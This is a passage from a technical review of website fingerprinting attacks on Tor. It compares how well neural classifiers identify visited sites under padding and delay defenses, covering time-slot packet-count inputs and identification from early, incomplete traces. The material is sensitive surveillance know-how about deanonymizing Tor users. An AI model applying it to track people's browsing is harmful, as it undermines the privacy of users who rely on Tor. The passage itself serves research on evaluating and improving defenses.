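| k-FP | 94.5 | 68.3 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 49.3 | 7.9 |
| DF | 98.4 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| Tik-Tok | 98.5 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 72.9 | 47.1 | 6.9 |
| Var-CNN | 98.9 | 94.7 | 79.2 | 87.5 | 47.7 | 3.1 |
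| RF | 98.8 | 96.6 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 67.4 | 8.5 |
| Extra data | 0 | 63 | 103 | 31 | 77 | 105 |
| Extra time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 5 | 43 |

Without obfuscation, the five classifiers' accuracies are within 5 points of one another. The gap between the best and the worst grows to 41 points under FRONT and 46 under RegulaTor. RF does best under every scheme, but the ranking of the others changes. k-FP is the weakest of the five under WTF-PAD and FRONT, but it beats DF by 28 points under RegulaTor, probably because it uses some timing information and DF uses none. Tik-Tok, which adds packet times to DF's input, scores 26 points higher than DF under RegulaTor.

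FRONT and Tamaraw added almost the same amount of data, but RF scored 93.3% against FRONT and 8.5% against Tamaraw. The main difference is that Tamaraw also delays packets. A sender who only adds dummy packets can fill a quiet stretch but can't flatten a peak, and the peaks still show when the page sent most of its data. RegulaTor's small delays, which add only 5% to loading time, reduced RF's accuracy far more than FRONT's larger volume of dummy packets did. Shen and colleagues also tried rounding the number of packets in each time window up to a power of two, without delaying any. This added 45% more data, and RF still scored 98.6%.

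The Walkie-Talkie column comes from different recordings, made on the live Tor network, with 100 sites and 400 traces of each. Each page load was paired with a random decoy page that was not among the 100 possible answers. The classifier therefore never had to choose between a site and its decoy, which is the choice Walkie-Talkie is designed to make difficult. This is why DF can score 71%, above the 50% ceiling that applies when both pages of a pair are possible answers.

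All of these figures are for an observer who knows the scheme's exact settings. Shen and colleagues relaxed this condition for WTF-PAD by training classifiers on a mixture of five waiting-time distributions and testing them on each separately. RF's accuracy stayed between 96.4% and 97.5%, while DF's ranged from 78.6% to 92.3%. The training mixture included every distribution tested, so the results don't show what happens when the observer hasn't anticipated the sender's setting.

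### Mixed obfuscation and newer schemes

An observer may also face users who run different schemes. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) obfuscated about 1,000 traces from each of 95 sites, choosing WTF-PAD, FRONT or Walkie-Talkie at random for each trace. They trained and tested eleven classifiers on the mixture.

| Classifier | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AWF, a smaller network that predates DF | Directions | 32% |
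| DF | Directions | 70% |
| Tik-Tok | Directions and times | 89% |
| Var-CNN | Directions and times | 90% |
| RF | Packet counts per time slot | 96% |

Classifiers with similar inputs scored similarly. Two others that aggregate traffic over time windows, Holmes and ARES, scored about 95%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the large number of dummy packets, which disrupt the order of packet directions but barely affect the times of real packets. Counting packets over fixed windows then smooths out the remaining disturbance.

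Mixing the schemes seems to have lowered the classifiers' accuracy only slightly. DF's separate scores are 90.9% under WTF-PAD, 76.9% under FRONT and 49.7% under simulated Walkie-Talkie, which average 72.5%, compared with 70% on the mixture. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different experiments, but it suggests that a retrained network can learn several schemes at once almost as well as one.

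*PrismWF* (2026) tested recent classifiers on harder traffic, in which several page loads overlap, and found that their accuracy still differed. The paper's own classifier, also called PrismWF, did best. Of the five sites it ranked most likely, 80% were correct under WTF-PAD, 83% under FRONT and 53% under RegulaTor. CountMamba, another recent classifier, fell to about 2.8% under RegulaTor when two pages overlapped. Newer classifiers can therefore fail under a particular scheme, as DF does.

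Some newer schemes try to make better use of each dummy. When FRONT picks a large w, it spreads its dummies thinly over much of the page load. *Practical and lightweight defense against website fingerprinting* (McGuan, Yu and Suh, 2024) proposes BRO, an alternative that gathers them in a dense cluster whose position changes on every visit. Half of BRO's dummies fall within an average of 1.5 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for FRONT. On new recordings of 100 sites, the larger version of BRO cut DF's accuracy from 72.2% to 43.0%, while FRONT with nearly the same extra data cut it to 54.2%.

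BRO's advantage over FRONT is narrower than this suggests. k-FP did about equally well against the same versions of BRO and FRONT, at 39.5% and 38.9%. On the recordings that Gong and Wang used to develop FRONT, k-FP recognized 62% of monitored visits under the smaller version of BRO and 48% under the smaller FRONT. The page loads in those recordings last longer, and k-FP's figure under BRO fell to 46% when McGuan and colleagues extended BRO's maximum window from 14 to 30 seconds. They didn't test Tik-Tok or RF, the classifiers that did best against FRONT in the 2023 comparison. In 2026, Fung, Swisher and colleagues measured DF at 74.1% under BRO in *Reproducing Deep Fingerprinting*, a student replication at Stanford.

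Palette groups websites into clusters and reshapes each page load in real time to fit burst patterns shared by its cluster. The strongest published result against it that Khajavi and Wang list is RF's 36.4% accuracy. RF's accuracy under RegulaTor is much higher, at 67.4%, but the two figures come from separate experiments. Palette has no formal limit on accuracy, so a better classifier could exceed 36.4%, as DF exceeded earlier results against WTF-PAD.

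### Why published figures disagree

Published accuracies for the same scheme and classifier can be far apart.

| Scheme and classifier | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD, DF | 89.5%, Fung and colleagues | 90.9%, Shen and colleagues |
| FRONT, DF | 54.2% to 58.8%, McGuan and colleagues | 76.9%, Shen and colleagues |
| FRONT, Tik-Tok | 66.0%, Holland | 84.8%, Shen and colleagues |
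| BRO, DF | 43.0% to 52.7%, McGuan and colleagues | 74.1%, Fung and colleagues |
| RegulaTor, Tik-Tok | 25.4%, Holland | 47.1%, Shen and colleagues |
| RegulaTor, DF | 21.0%, Shen and colleagues | 81.8%, Fung and colleagues |
| Tamaraw, DF | 6.9%, Shen and colleagues | 26.1%, Fung and colleagues |

The largest gap, for DF under RegulaTor, probably comes from the simulators or their settings. Both groups used the same recordings, and the classifier is probably not the cause, because Fung and colleagues rebuilt DF to the original design and came within about 2 points of Shen and colleagues both without obfuscation and under WTF-PAD. The results differ widely for RegulaTor and Tamaraw, whose protection depends on the sending rates, and the replication found less protection in both cases. Shen and colleagues report that their RegulaTor added 77% more data. Fung and colleagues give no settings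 or overheads and describe RegulaTor as sending the same total volume, which doesn't fit a scheme that fills its surges with dummies. Shen and colleagues' 21% is therefore the better guide to RegulaTor as designed. Holland's 25.4% for Tik-Tok is also low, although Shen and colleagues got nearly twice that with the same classifier.

Differences in how traffic was recorded explain much of the gap between studies of DF under FRONT and BRO. McGuan and colleagues logged cells inside the Tor software and stopped after 15 seconds, and DF reached only 72.2% accuracy on their traces before any obfuscation. The results are closer when measured as the drop from each group's own starting accuracy. BRO lowered DF's accuracy by 20 to 29 points in the McGuan test and 22 in the Stanford replication. FRONT lowered it by 13 to 18 points in the McGuan test and 22 in the test by Shen and colleagues, whose version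 of FRONT added about three times as much data.

The amount of training traffic and the size of the network may also affect accuracy. In *Local Order Matters*, published in November 2026, a network about a quarter to a third of DF's size, using directions alone, reached 94.1% accuracy without obfuscation and 54.2% under FRONT. It was trained on 350 traces per site, versus 900 in the test by Shen and colleagues. Since FRONT pads each visit differently, a classifier probably needs many examples to learn which variation comes from the padding.

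Processing errors can also shift the results. When Fung and colleagues recorded their own traffic, DF scored only 37%. Their code was counting network packets, including empty acknowledgments, instead of Tor cells. The mistake affected all three of the group's independent recording efforts. Correcting it raised the score to 48%.

Overheads are just as hard to compare. For FRONT, Mathews and colleagues calculated 48% extra data across all traffic, but 339% when they averaged the overheads of individual pages. Suppose a sender adds 1,000 dummy cells to each of two pages, one of 500 cells and the other of 9,500. Total traffic grows by 20%, but the average of the two pages' overheads is 105%. The total is the better measure of the load on the network. The average is higher because small pages carry much more padding for their size.

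### Two re-evaluations

Mathews and colleagues set out to compare recent schemes under equal conditions. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they recorded ten pages, not just the home page, from each of 95 sites, twenty times per page. They chose or adapted a classifier for each scheme, and for the randomized schemes they often ran the simulator many times on each training trace. Accuracy against BiMorphing, which its designers had tested only on older classifiers, rose from a reported 19% to 81%. Accuracy was 81.8% against FRONT and 76.1% against Interspace, the best padding-only scheme, which added 98% more data. DynaFlow, which also delays packets, reduced accuracy to 38.3% but added 141% more data.

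In *A comprehensive analysis of website fingerprinting defenses on Tor*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) criticized earlier experiments for unreasonable settings. They re-tested defenses on public recordings with a new setup and also found that many were less effective than their designers had claimed.

Some of the designers have taken part in this reassessment. One of WTF-PAD's designers and both of RegulaTor's co-wrote *SoK*, which re-tested nine schemes but not RegulaTor. Wang, who helped design FRONT and Walkie-Talkie, argued in *The One-Page Setting* (2021) that the usual test, telling 95 sites apart, is too hard for the observer and so makes weak schemes look strong. Deciding whether a trace comes from one particular page is easier, and FRONT and Tamaraw both failed this one-page test.

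Mathews and colleagues nevertheless argue against waiting for a perfect scheme. Even a modest loss of accuracy produces many more false alarms, which might deter a censor. But in their open-world test, the classifier still caught 71% of monitored visits under FRONT at 97% precision, and they doubt that Tor's developers and users would accept the extra traffic for that level of protection.

### What the simulations leave out

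On a real network, dummy packets share relays and connections with real traffic and can slow it down, even if a simulator that inserts them shows no delay. Witwer, Holland and Hopper (2022) simulated an entire Tor network with padding in use and found that schemes described as "zero-delay" do cause delay. The zeros for WTF-PAD and FRONT in the 2023 table therefore mean only that the script holds back no real packets. Witwer and colleagues proposed measuring how long a download takes to reach successive byte counts, which also captures slowdowns in the middle of a page.

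Simulating deliberate delays is harder, because a late packet can change what the other side sends next. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and overhead could differ in practice, especially for schemes that hold back packets. Mathews and colleagues warn that a sudden influx of traffic could fill the queues of schemes that send at fixed rates and exhaust a relay's memory.

Walkie-Talkie can't run on a live network exactly as simulated, because the simulator is given the end of each burst, while a relay can't tell whether more packets are coming. Recordings of earlier visits don't solve this, since repeated visits to a page rarely produce the same bursts. When Rahman and colleagues built it for the live network, they had to make the relay wait a fixed time before treating a burst as finished, and these waits added up over the page. Timing also mattered much less on live traffic,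 where Tik-Tok beat DF by only 2 points, compared with 47 on simulated traces, though the two tests paired pages differently.

Simulated timing can also give the classifier an unrealistic advantage. The simulator for Interspace produces more precise timestamps than a real network would, and a classifier might use that precision to recognize dummies. Mathews and colleagues rounded the times to 10 milliseconds to prevent this.

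Tor can already run some padding schemes. *Tor circuit fingerprinting defenses using adaptive padding* (2021) describes its framework, which is based on WTF-PAD and was deployed to disguise the circuits that clients use to reach onion services (sites hosted inside Tor). The framework sends dummy cells according to preset rules but can't delay real cells, so it can't run RegulaTor or Tamaraw. As of 2023 it couldn't run FRONT either, because FRONT's padding rate depends on the time since the page load began. Interspace was designed for the framework and works with it.

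Schemes that delay cells can instead run as pluggable transports, add-on programs that disguise traffic between the client and a special entry relay called a bridge. Palette runs this way on live traffic. However, most Tor users don't connect through bridges, and the disguise doesn't protect against an observer at the bridge.

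## Controlled comparisons of input representations

RF beat DF under every scheme in the 2023 comparison, but the two classifiers differ in both input and network, so their scores don't show which difference mattered. Researchers have separated the effects of input and network by feeding several input representations to the same network and by measuring the representations without any classifier.

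### Building a Traffic Aggregation Matrix

RF's input, the TAM, is a matrix with one row for outgoing packets, one row for incoming packets, and one column for each time slot. Each entry is the number of packets that traveled in that direction during that slot. Shen and colleagues use 44-millisecond slots and cover only the first 80 seconds, which gives about 1,800 columns.

Take a trace of five packets: an outgoing one at 3 ms, incoming ones at 10 and 12 ms, an outgoing one at 50 ms and an incoming one at 60 ms. Its TAM is:

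| | Slot 1 (0 to 44 ms) | Slot 2 (44 to 88 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 1 | 1 |
| Incoming | 2 | 1 |

Now the sender inserts an outgoing dummy at 5 ms. The direction sequence changes from + − − + − to + + − − + −, so four of the six positions hold a different value. In the TAM, only the outgoing count for slot 1 changes, from 1 to 2. Likewise, in a trace with thousands of packets, one early dummy shifts every later entry in the direction sequence but changes a single entry of the TAM.

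Counting also makes the TAM less sensitive to small delays. If the sender holds the packet at 12 ms until 30 ms, the TAM stays the same, but holding it until 47 ms moves it into slot 2 and changes two entries. However, counting discards the order of packets within a slot, so + − − and − − + give the same counts.

The size of a TAM depends on the slot length and the time covered, not on the number of packets. To keep the comparison fair, Shen and colleagues still cut each trace after 5,000 packets, as Sirinam and Juarez did for DF. Padding adds packets, so the cut removes more real traffic from padded traces. Without the cut, RF's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.8% under FRONT and from 67.4% to 69.2% under RegulaTor. Letting neighboring slots overlap by a quarter made no clear difference.

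### Measuring inputs without a classifier

Shen and colleagues chose packet counts as the input representation by measuring information leakage on 100 traces from each of 95 sites, with no obfuscation and under WTF-PAD, FRONT and Walkie-Talkie. The candidates included the statistics used by three older classifiers, sequences of packet directions and times, burst sizes, and packets per second. The leakage of the statistics and the per-packet sequences varied considerably between schemes. Packets per second leaked almost as much under WTF-PAD and FRONT as without obfuscation.

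This test supports TAM only indirectly, because it measured features one at a time and used one-second slots, more than twenty times as long as TAM's. It also covers only two schemes, both of which add packets without delaying any. Packets per second already made up 126 of the 3,043 features that Li and colleagues measured in 2017, and k-FP already used them. Since k-FP reached only 52.7% under FRONT, including a robust feature in the input is evidently not enough. The finer slots, the neural network, or both must account for the rest of RF's advantage.

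Shen and colleagues then measured how far obfuscation moves a trace in each representation, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares two collections of data by the similarity of their members, where identical items score 1 and very different ones score close to 0:

MMD² = (average similarity within the first collection) + (average similarity within the second) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

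If both collections follow the same pattern, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each collection but only 0.6 between them, MMD is √(0.8 + 0.8 − 1.2), or about 0.63. Shen and colleagues calculated this distance between each site's original and obfuscated traces, then averaged it over the 95 sites.

In the first experiment, the extra loading time was fixed at 10% while the extra data was raised to 80%, using random dummies, WTF-PAD and FRONT. The distance for TAM hardly changed, and at high overheads it was much smaller than for directions alone or for Tik-Tok's combination of times and directions. In the second, the extra data was fixed at 30% while the delays were increased. TAM had the smallest distance while the extra loading time stayed below about 15%, but its distance grew with the delays. Under WTF-PAD, delays also changed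 the direction sequences, which contain no times, because longer gaps between bursts give WTF-PAD more places to put dummies.

The MMD results matter only alongside evidence that TAM keeps enough information to identify sites. A representation that turned every trace into the same number would have a distance of zero but be useless for telling sites apart.

### Why slots can be too short or too long

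Shen and colleagues tested six slot lengths from 22 to 352 milliseconds, with no obfuscation and under WTF-PAD, FRONT and Walkie-Talkie. Accuracy rose and then fell as the slots grew longer.

With 22-millisecond slots, the matrix has more than 7,000 entries for at most 5,000 packets, and because packets arrive in clusters, most entries are zero. A packet that arrives a few milliseconds late can also easily land in the next column. If the slots were short enough to hold at most one packet each, the TAM would record the exact timing of every packet, including the noise.

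With 352-millisecond slots, only about 230 columns remain, and a request often shares a slot with its reply. If one slot covered the whole page load, only the packet totals for each direction would remain, and FRONT changes those at random on every visit.

The best slot length also depends on the classifier and the traffic. *PrismWF*, which combines slots at several time scales, did better with shorter slots. On unobfuscated traffic from five overlapping page loads, 88.6% of the five sites it ranked highest were correct with 10-millisecond slots, 88.0% with 20, 85.9% with 40 and 82.2% with 80. Its network can merge short slots itself, which probably makes sparse input less of a problem.

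### One network, three inputs

To separate the effect of the input from that of the network, Shen and colleagues fed TAM into DF's network. That network accepts a single row of numbers, so they alternated the outgoing and incoming counts and gave them opposite signs. Tik-Tok also uses DF's network, so its scores from the same experiments allow comparison with a third input. The table gives accuracy in percent.

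| Obfuscation | Directions, DF's network | Times and directions, DF's network (Tik-Tok) | TAM, DF's network | TAM, RF's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| WTF-PAD | 90.9 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| FRONT | 76.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| Walkie-Talkie | 71.0 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 93.9 |
| RegulaTor | 21.0 | 47.1 | 62.7 | 67.4 |

Replacing directions with TAM raised the accuracy of DF's network by 14 points under FRONT and 42 under RegulaTor. Then replacing DF's network with RF's, which reads both rows of the TAM together, added only 2 and 5 points. Most of RF's advantage over DF therefore comes from its input. Without obfuscation, TAM did slightly worse than directions in DF's network, so the detail TAM discards has some value.

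TAM differs from a direction sequence in that it contains timing and groups packets into slots. The Tik-Tok column helps to separate these two effects, though Shen and colleagues don't draw this comparison themselves. Under FRONT, exact times added 8 points and grouping added another 6 or 7. Under RegulaTor, the gains were 26 and 16 points. Under Walkie-Talkie, exact times added only 2 points and grouping added 16. Timing therefore helps, but under obfuscation it helps a classifier more when the input records it coarsely.

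### What shuffling the packets shows

A direction-only classifier still identifies many sites under FRONT, so packet order must retain useful information after padding. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu and colleagues tested how much a network depends on that order by comparing their small direction-only network with three classifiers that use hand-made features calculated from the same directions. Under FRONT, the network reached 54.2%. The best of the three, a random forest using 53 features modeled on k-FP's, reached 38.5%, and the others reached 30.7% and 25.0%. Without obfuscation, the network led the best feature-based classifier by only 1.8 points, 94.1% to 92.3%.

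They then shuffled the packets of every trace, mixing real packets and dummies, and retrained the network on the shuffled traffic. Shuffling preserves the length of a trace and the number of packets in each direction but destroys the order of the packets. Accuracy fell to 7.6%, compared with about 1% for random guessing, so the totals alone gave the network very little information about the site.

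The paper's title refers to local order, the arrangement of neighboring packets, but shuffling a whole trace also destroys its coarse order. Suppose 40% of a page's first 500 packets are outgoing and only 5% of the next 500. After shuffling, about 22% of the packets in each half are outgoing. A TAM preserves the difference between the halves and discards only the arrangement within each slot. RF's 93.3% under FRONT shows that a classifier can do very well without this fine arrangement if its input records when the packets arrived. The shuffling result is therefore compatible with TAM's success.

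Shuffling packets only within short stretches, say 20 at a time, would separate the effects of local and coarse order. If accuracy stayed near 54%, coarse order would be enough. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test, and they acknowledge that theirs does not isolate local order. In their comparison with hand-made features, they withheld timing from every method and simplified the older classifiers, so 38.5% is not the score of the full k-FP, which also uses timing.

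### Restoring detail inside the slots

By 2025, Cui and colleagues listed coarse-grained representations among the emerging challenges in website fingerprinting. Most later designs have kept TAM's time slots and added information to them.

*WFCAT* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) replaces each count with a histogram of inter-arrival times, the gaps between each packet and the one before it. For every slot and direction, it counts the packets in each of nine ranges of gap length, which are narrow for short gaps and wide for long ones.

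The five-packet trace has gaps of 0, 7, 2, 38 and 10 ms. With just three ranges (under 10 ms, 10 to 100 ms, and longer), all three packets in slot 1 count as short and both packets in slot 2 count as medium. An outgoing dummy at 5 ms changes one entry, exactly as in the TAM. An incoming dummy at 45 ms changes three entries, compared with one in the TAM, because it adds a medium incoming gap and also cuts the gap before the packet at 50 ms from 38 ms to 5 ms, which moves that packet from the medium range to the short one. The histogram therefore records more than the TAM but is easier to disturb.

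Gong and colleagues tested their design on new recordings of 100 sites with 100 traces each. They also recorded live traffic protected by Surakav, a scheme that uses a trained generator to choose the traffic pattern and adjusts it as the page loads. They ran the other schemes in simulation. Combining their separate tests gives every pairing of the two inputs with the two networks, with accuracy in percent:

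| Input | Network | No obfuscation | FRONT | RegulaTor | Surakav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | RF's | 92.4 | 85.2 | 38.5 | 30.9 |
| Gap histograms | RF's | 88.6 | 87.6 | 40.8 | 36.3 |
| TAM | WFCAT's | 94.1 | 88.4 | 47.6 | 49.8 |
| Gap histograms | WFCAT's | 94.5 | 93.2 | 47.8 | 59.1 |

In this comparison, the network matters more than the input. Under Surakav, replacing TAM with histograms raises accuracy by 5 points in RF's network and 9 in WFCAT's, while replacing RF's network with WFCAT's raises it by 19 points with TAM and 23 with histograms. Under RegulaTor, histograms add about 2 points in RF's network and almost nothing in WFCAT's. Without obfuscation, they lower the accuracy of RF's network by 4 points. WFCAT's network detects patterns of several widths at once and learns how much weight to give each range of gaps, which may be why it makes better use of histograms.

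These results are consistent with the 2023 experiment, in which the input mattered most. Shen and colleagues compared a packet sequence with counts per slot, whereas Gong and colleagues compared two kinds of counts per slot. Once a classifier has the coarse timing, improving the network can help more than adding detail to the input.

Gong and colleagues attribute the value of gaps to the way many schemes work. RegulaTor, for example, sends waiting packets once they have waited too long, so the timing depends on the page. Tamaraw's constant sending rates reveal much less, and WFCAT reached only 8.0% against it, slightly below RF's 8.9%. Palette also held up, with WFCAT reaching 16.5% and RF 15.5%.

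Inputs based on time slots also seem to need fewer examples. On these small recordings, DF scored 48.6% under FRONT, far below the 76.9% that Shen and colleagues measured with ten times as many traces per site. RF fell much less, from 93.3% to 85.2%. WFCAT, trained on 30 traces per site, outperformed all six other classifiers trained on 90. Differences between the recordings may explain part of this, but a network given packet counts doesn't have to learn from examples that exact packet positions are unreliable.

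### Several time scales at once

In the overlapping page loads that *PrismWF* deals with, packets from other sites disturb the trace in much the same way as dummies. The classifier uses slots of 20 milliseconds over 160 seconds and records six numbers for each slot:

- the numbers of outgoing and incoming packets
- how often the direction switches from outgoing to incoming, and how often it switches back
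- the average time gap at each kind of switch

Four parts of the network summarize the trace at different scales. The coarsest divides the 160 seconds into 3 pieces of about 50 seconds each, and the finest into 64 pieces of 2.5 seconds. Each coarse summary then uses the fine ones from the same part of the trace. This lets the classifier combine a general pattern, such as a surge lasting several seconds, with the details inside it.

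The paper tests PrismWF under simulated obfuscation against three other classifiers designed for overlapping page loads. The table shows the percentage of the five highest-ranked sites that were correct when five page loads overlapped.

| Classifier | Input | WTF-PAD | FRONT | RegulaTor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMWF (2023) | Packet sequence | 44.2 | 41.1 | 17.5 |
| CountMamba (2025) | Counts per time window | 59.2 | 65.3 | 5.7 |
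| ARES | Packet and burst features per window | 74.3 | 78.2 | 52.9 |
| PrismWF (2026) | Six features per slot, four scales | 79.9 | 83.3 | 53.3 |

Under WTF-PAD and FRONT, the three classifiers that group packets by time do better than the one that receives the packet sequence. Under RegulaTor, CountMamba again fails almost completely, and PrismWF leads ARES by less than half a point. So grouping packets by time doesn't guarantee good results when the sender delays packets, and the rest of the classifier's design matters a great deal.

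*PrismWF* further tests how much each addition contributes, using mean average precision, a score that also rewards a classifier for ranking the correct sites first. With five overlapping page loads, the full input scored 92.0%, packet counts alone 89.6%, direction switches alone 73.4%, and the gaps at those switches alone 73.2%. With two page loads, counts alone came within a point of the full input. Packet counts therefore carry most of the useful information, and the extra features help more as the traffic becomes more mixed.

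Using several scales also helped more when more page loads overlapped. With two overlapping loads, 89.3% of the top-ranked sites were correct using the finest scale alone and 89.1% using all four. With five, the figures were 85.3% and 88.0%. All of these component tests used traffic without obfuscation, so they don't show which features or scales help most under padding.

One test did use obfuscation on the live Tor network. In August 2026, the researchers recorded traffic from 96 sites under DeTorrent, which uses a trained generator to place dummy packets. With two page loads, 85.0% of PrismWF's top-ranked sites were correct, compared with 84.1% for ARES. With five, the scores were 54.8% and 49.2%.

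### What time-based input costs

A classifier that uses packet arrival times depends on the network's speed. The table shows how many entries of each representation change when the sender adds an outgoing dummy packet to the five-packet trace, and when a slower connection makes every packet after the first arrive 40 milliseconds later.

| Representation | Dummy at 5 ms | Dummy at 11 ms | Slower connection |
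|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Times and directions | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Burst lengths | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| TAM | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Burst lengths also make the input coarser, by grouping consecutive packets that travel in the same direction. The dummy packet at 5 ms lengthens the first outgoing burst. The one at 11 ms splits an incoming burst in two, which shifts every later burst two positions further along the sequence. The slower connection does not affect the directions or burst lengths, but it changes TAM more than either dummy packet does.

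*End-to-End Multi-Tab Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2022) uses burst lengths and leaves out times to withstand changes in the network. The input is also only about a tenth as long as the packet sequence, which makes training faster. But leaving out times discards the information that let Tik-Tok outperform DF against padding.

Slow connections are a weakness of TAM. Without obfuscation, when Shen and colleagues trained on faster page loads and tested on the slowest, RF was the least accurate of four classifiers. *PrismWF* describes a similar risk for its fixed slots, because large changes in timing can push packets into neighboring slots, and a delayed packet can fall outside the 160-second window.

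Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed *SCSM* to keep the benefits of counting packets in time windows without tying the classifier to one network speed. It starts from CountMamba's input, which records four numbers per window: outgoing packets, incoming packets, the distance to the last non-empty window, and the number of separate packet clusters. Each training example uses a random window length between 5 and 50 milliseconds. To classify a trace, SCSM processes it at five window lengths and averages the results.

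Changing the window length imitates a change in speed. If a connection takes twice as long to deliver every packet, windows twice as long produce the same counts. There are always 2,700 windows, so the shortest cover 13.5 seconds in total, in fine detail, and the longest cover 135 seconds. SCSM adds any later packets to the last window instead of discarding them.

Deng and colleagues tested SCSM on traffic recorded through guards in four new locations, with ten labeled training traces per site from each location. It averaged 96.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for Tik-Tok, 90.3% for DF and 89.8% for RF. Unlike the other three, SCSM was also pretrained on unlabeled traffic, so the varying windows probably explain only part of its lead.

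In the same paper, counts didn't always beat packet sequences when training data was scarce. With ten traces per site from each of four older datasets, RF averaged 68.3%, Tik-Tok 53.6% and DF 48.5%. The order reversed on traffic recorded with Chrome instead of Tor Browser, also with ten traces per site. There, DF reached 62.4%, Tik-Tok 61.3%, RF 45.5% and CountMamba 41.1%.

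## Experiments on early and incomplete traffic

The classifiers described so far received whole page loads, or at least the first 5,000 cells. An observer who wants to act while a page is still loading, for instance by blocking it, has to identify the page from the first part of the trace. Some senders also have to predict the page before it finishes loading. Adaptive Tamaraw does this to choose its sending rates.

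Traces can also be incomplete by accident. An observer can't see when a page has finished, so researchers record up to a fixed limit, which for DF is 120 seconds and 5,000 packets. *Robust and Reliable Early-Stage Website Fingerprinting Attacks via Spatial-Temporal Distribution Analysis* (Deng, Li and Xu, 2024) found that about 5% of 10,000 popular sites exceed one of these limits. More than 58% need less than 60 seconds or fewer than 2,500 packets, so an observer who keeps recording after those pages finish collects unrelated traffic.

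### How far accuracy falls

In their 2025 comparison of eleven classifiers, Deng and colleagues cut traces from 95 sites after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the loading time. The table gives the accuracy of six of the classifiers, in percent.

| Classifier | 20% of loading time | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 3 | 8 | 19 | 49 |
| Tik-Tok | 12 | 37 | 70 | 92 |
| DF | 13 | 41 | 75 | 93 |
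| Var-CNN | 12 | 43 | 77 | 94 |
| RF | 25 | 70 | 92 | 97 |
| Holmes | 51 | 90 | 97 | 98 |

All six classifiers do much worse when given only the first fifth of a page load, but RF and Holmes recover with less of the load than the others need. Exact packet times don't help here, since Tik-Tok, which uses them, scores slightly below DF at every cutoff. RF, which counts packets per time slot, leads DF by 29 points at 40% of the load.

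The three designers of Holmes also worked on this comparison, so it isn't an independent check. It mostly agrees with their 2024 results, but ARES scored 43% at the 40% cut in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Why the first part of a trace is hard to classify

The start of a trace contains less information than the whole, so cutting a trace short can't lower the Bayes error. The first few packets mostly set up the connection and look much the same for every site.

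Training only on complete traces also makes cut traces harder to classify. In the invented ten-packet trace from the first section, the first 40% of the loading time ends at 176 milliseconds, when the observer has recorded one outgoing packet, one incoming and another outgoing. DF would receive +1, −1, +1 and then zeros, the same input as for a complete page of three packets. A network trained only on complete traces learns that early zeros mean a small page, so it probably mistakes many cut traces for small sites.

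DF's precision and recall fit this explanation. At the 20% cut, its precision averaged 38% over the 95 sites, but its recall averaged only 13%. Such a gap can appear when most wrong guesses go to a few labels. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 100 visits to a small site. It also gives that label to 90 of the 100 visits to each of two larger sites, and labels the other 10 correctly. It is right on 120 of 300 visits, so its average recall is 40%. Its precision is 36% for the small site and 100% for each larger one, an average of 79%.

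Researchers can cut a trace at exactly 40% because they have the complete recording, but an observer knows only the elapsed time and the number of packets so far. After five seconds, most of a small page may have loaded, or only a tenth of a large one. So even with a classifier trained for each stage of loading, the observer wouldn't know which one to use.

Results for "40% of a trace" may also describe quite different amounts of traffic, depending on whether the researcher measures loading time or counts packets. In the invented trace, the first 40% of the loading time contains three of the ten packets, but the first 40% of the packets takes 260 milliseconds, or 59% of the loading time.

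Padding can make all of this worse, particularly Gong and Wang's FRONT scheme, which concentrates its dummy packets near the start. Suppose a page sends 2,000 real packets evenly over 30 seconds, and FRONT adds 2,000 dummies with its peak at 5 seconds. Over the whole load, half of the packets are dummies. In the first 6 seconds, or 20% of the load, the observer sees 400 real packets and about 1,030 dummies, so 72% of the traffic is padding. By 12 seconds, FRONT has sent 94% of its dummies, but the page has sent only 40% of its real packets.

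### How Holmes works

Holmes is designed to address three of these difficulties. It trains on both shortened and complete traces, chooses where to shorten them separately for each site, and waits for more traffic when its prediction is uncertain.

Its designers start by finding out when each site's traffic becomes recognizable. They take RF and apply SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, here RF's time slots. The importance of slot i is

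φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ O(S with i) − O(S) ]

where n is the number of slots, the sum runs over every set S of the other slots, and O(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only the slots in S. In other words, SHAP measures how much slot i adds to each possible combination of the others and takes a weighted average.

With only two slots, for example, the model might give the right site a score of 0.1 with neither slot, 0.5 with slot 1 alone, 0.3 with slot 2 alone and 0.9 with both. Slot 1 adds 0.4 on its own and 0.6 when slot 2 is already there, so its importance is the average, 0.5. Slot 2 adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its importance is 0.3. The two importances add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The number of combinations doubles with every extra slot, so Deng and colleagues use a faster approximation. They average the result over ten traces from each site.

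Holmes then adds up the importance from the start of the page load and notes when the total passes 30% and 60%. It makes two shortened copies of each of that site's complete training traces by erasing everything after a random point between these two times. If a site passes 30% after 15% of the load and 60% after 35%, its shortened copies end somewhere between 15% and 35% of the load. A site whose distinctive content arrives later gets longer copies.

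Holmes's input extends RF's packet counts. For each 80-millisecond slot it records the number of packets, the number of bursts and the average burst size in each direction. A neural network turns this matrix into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that serves as a position in space. Supervised contrastive learning trains the network to place traces from the same site close together and traces from different sites far apart. For a trace i, the loss that the training tries to lower is

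Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) × Σ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / γ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zₙ / γ) ]

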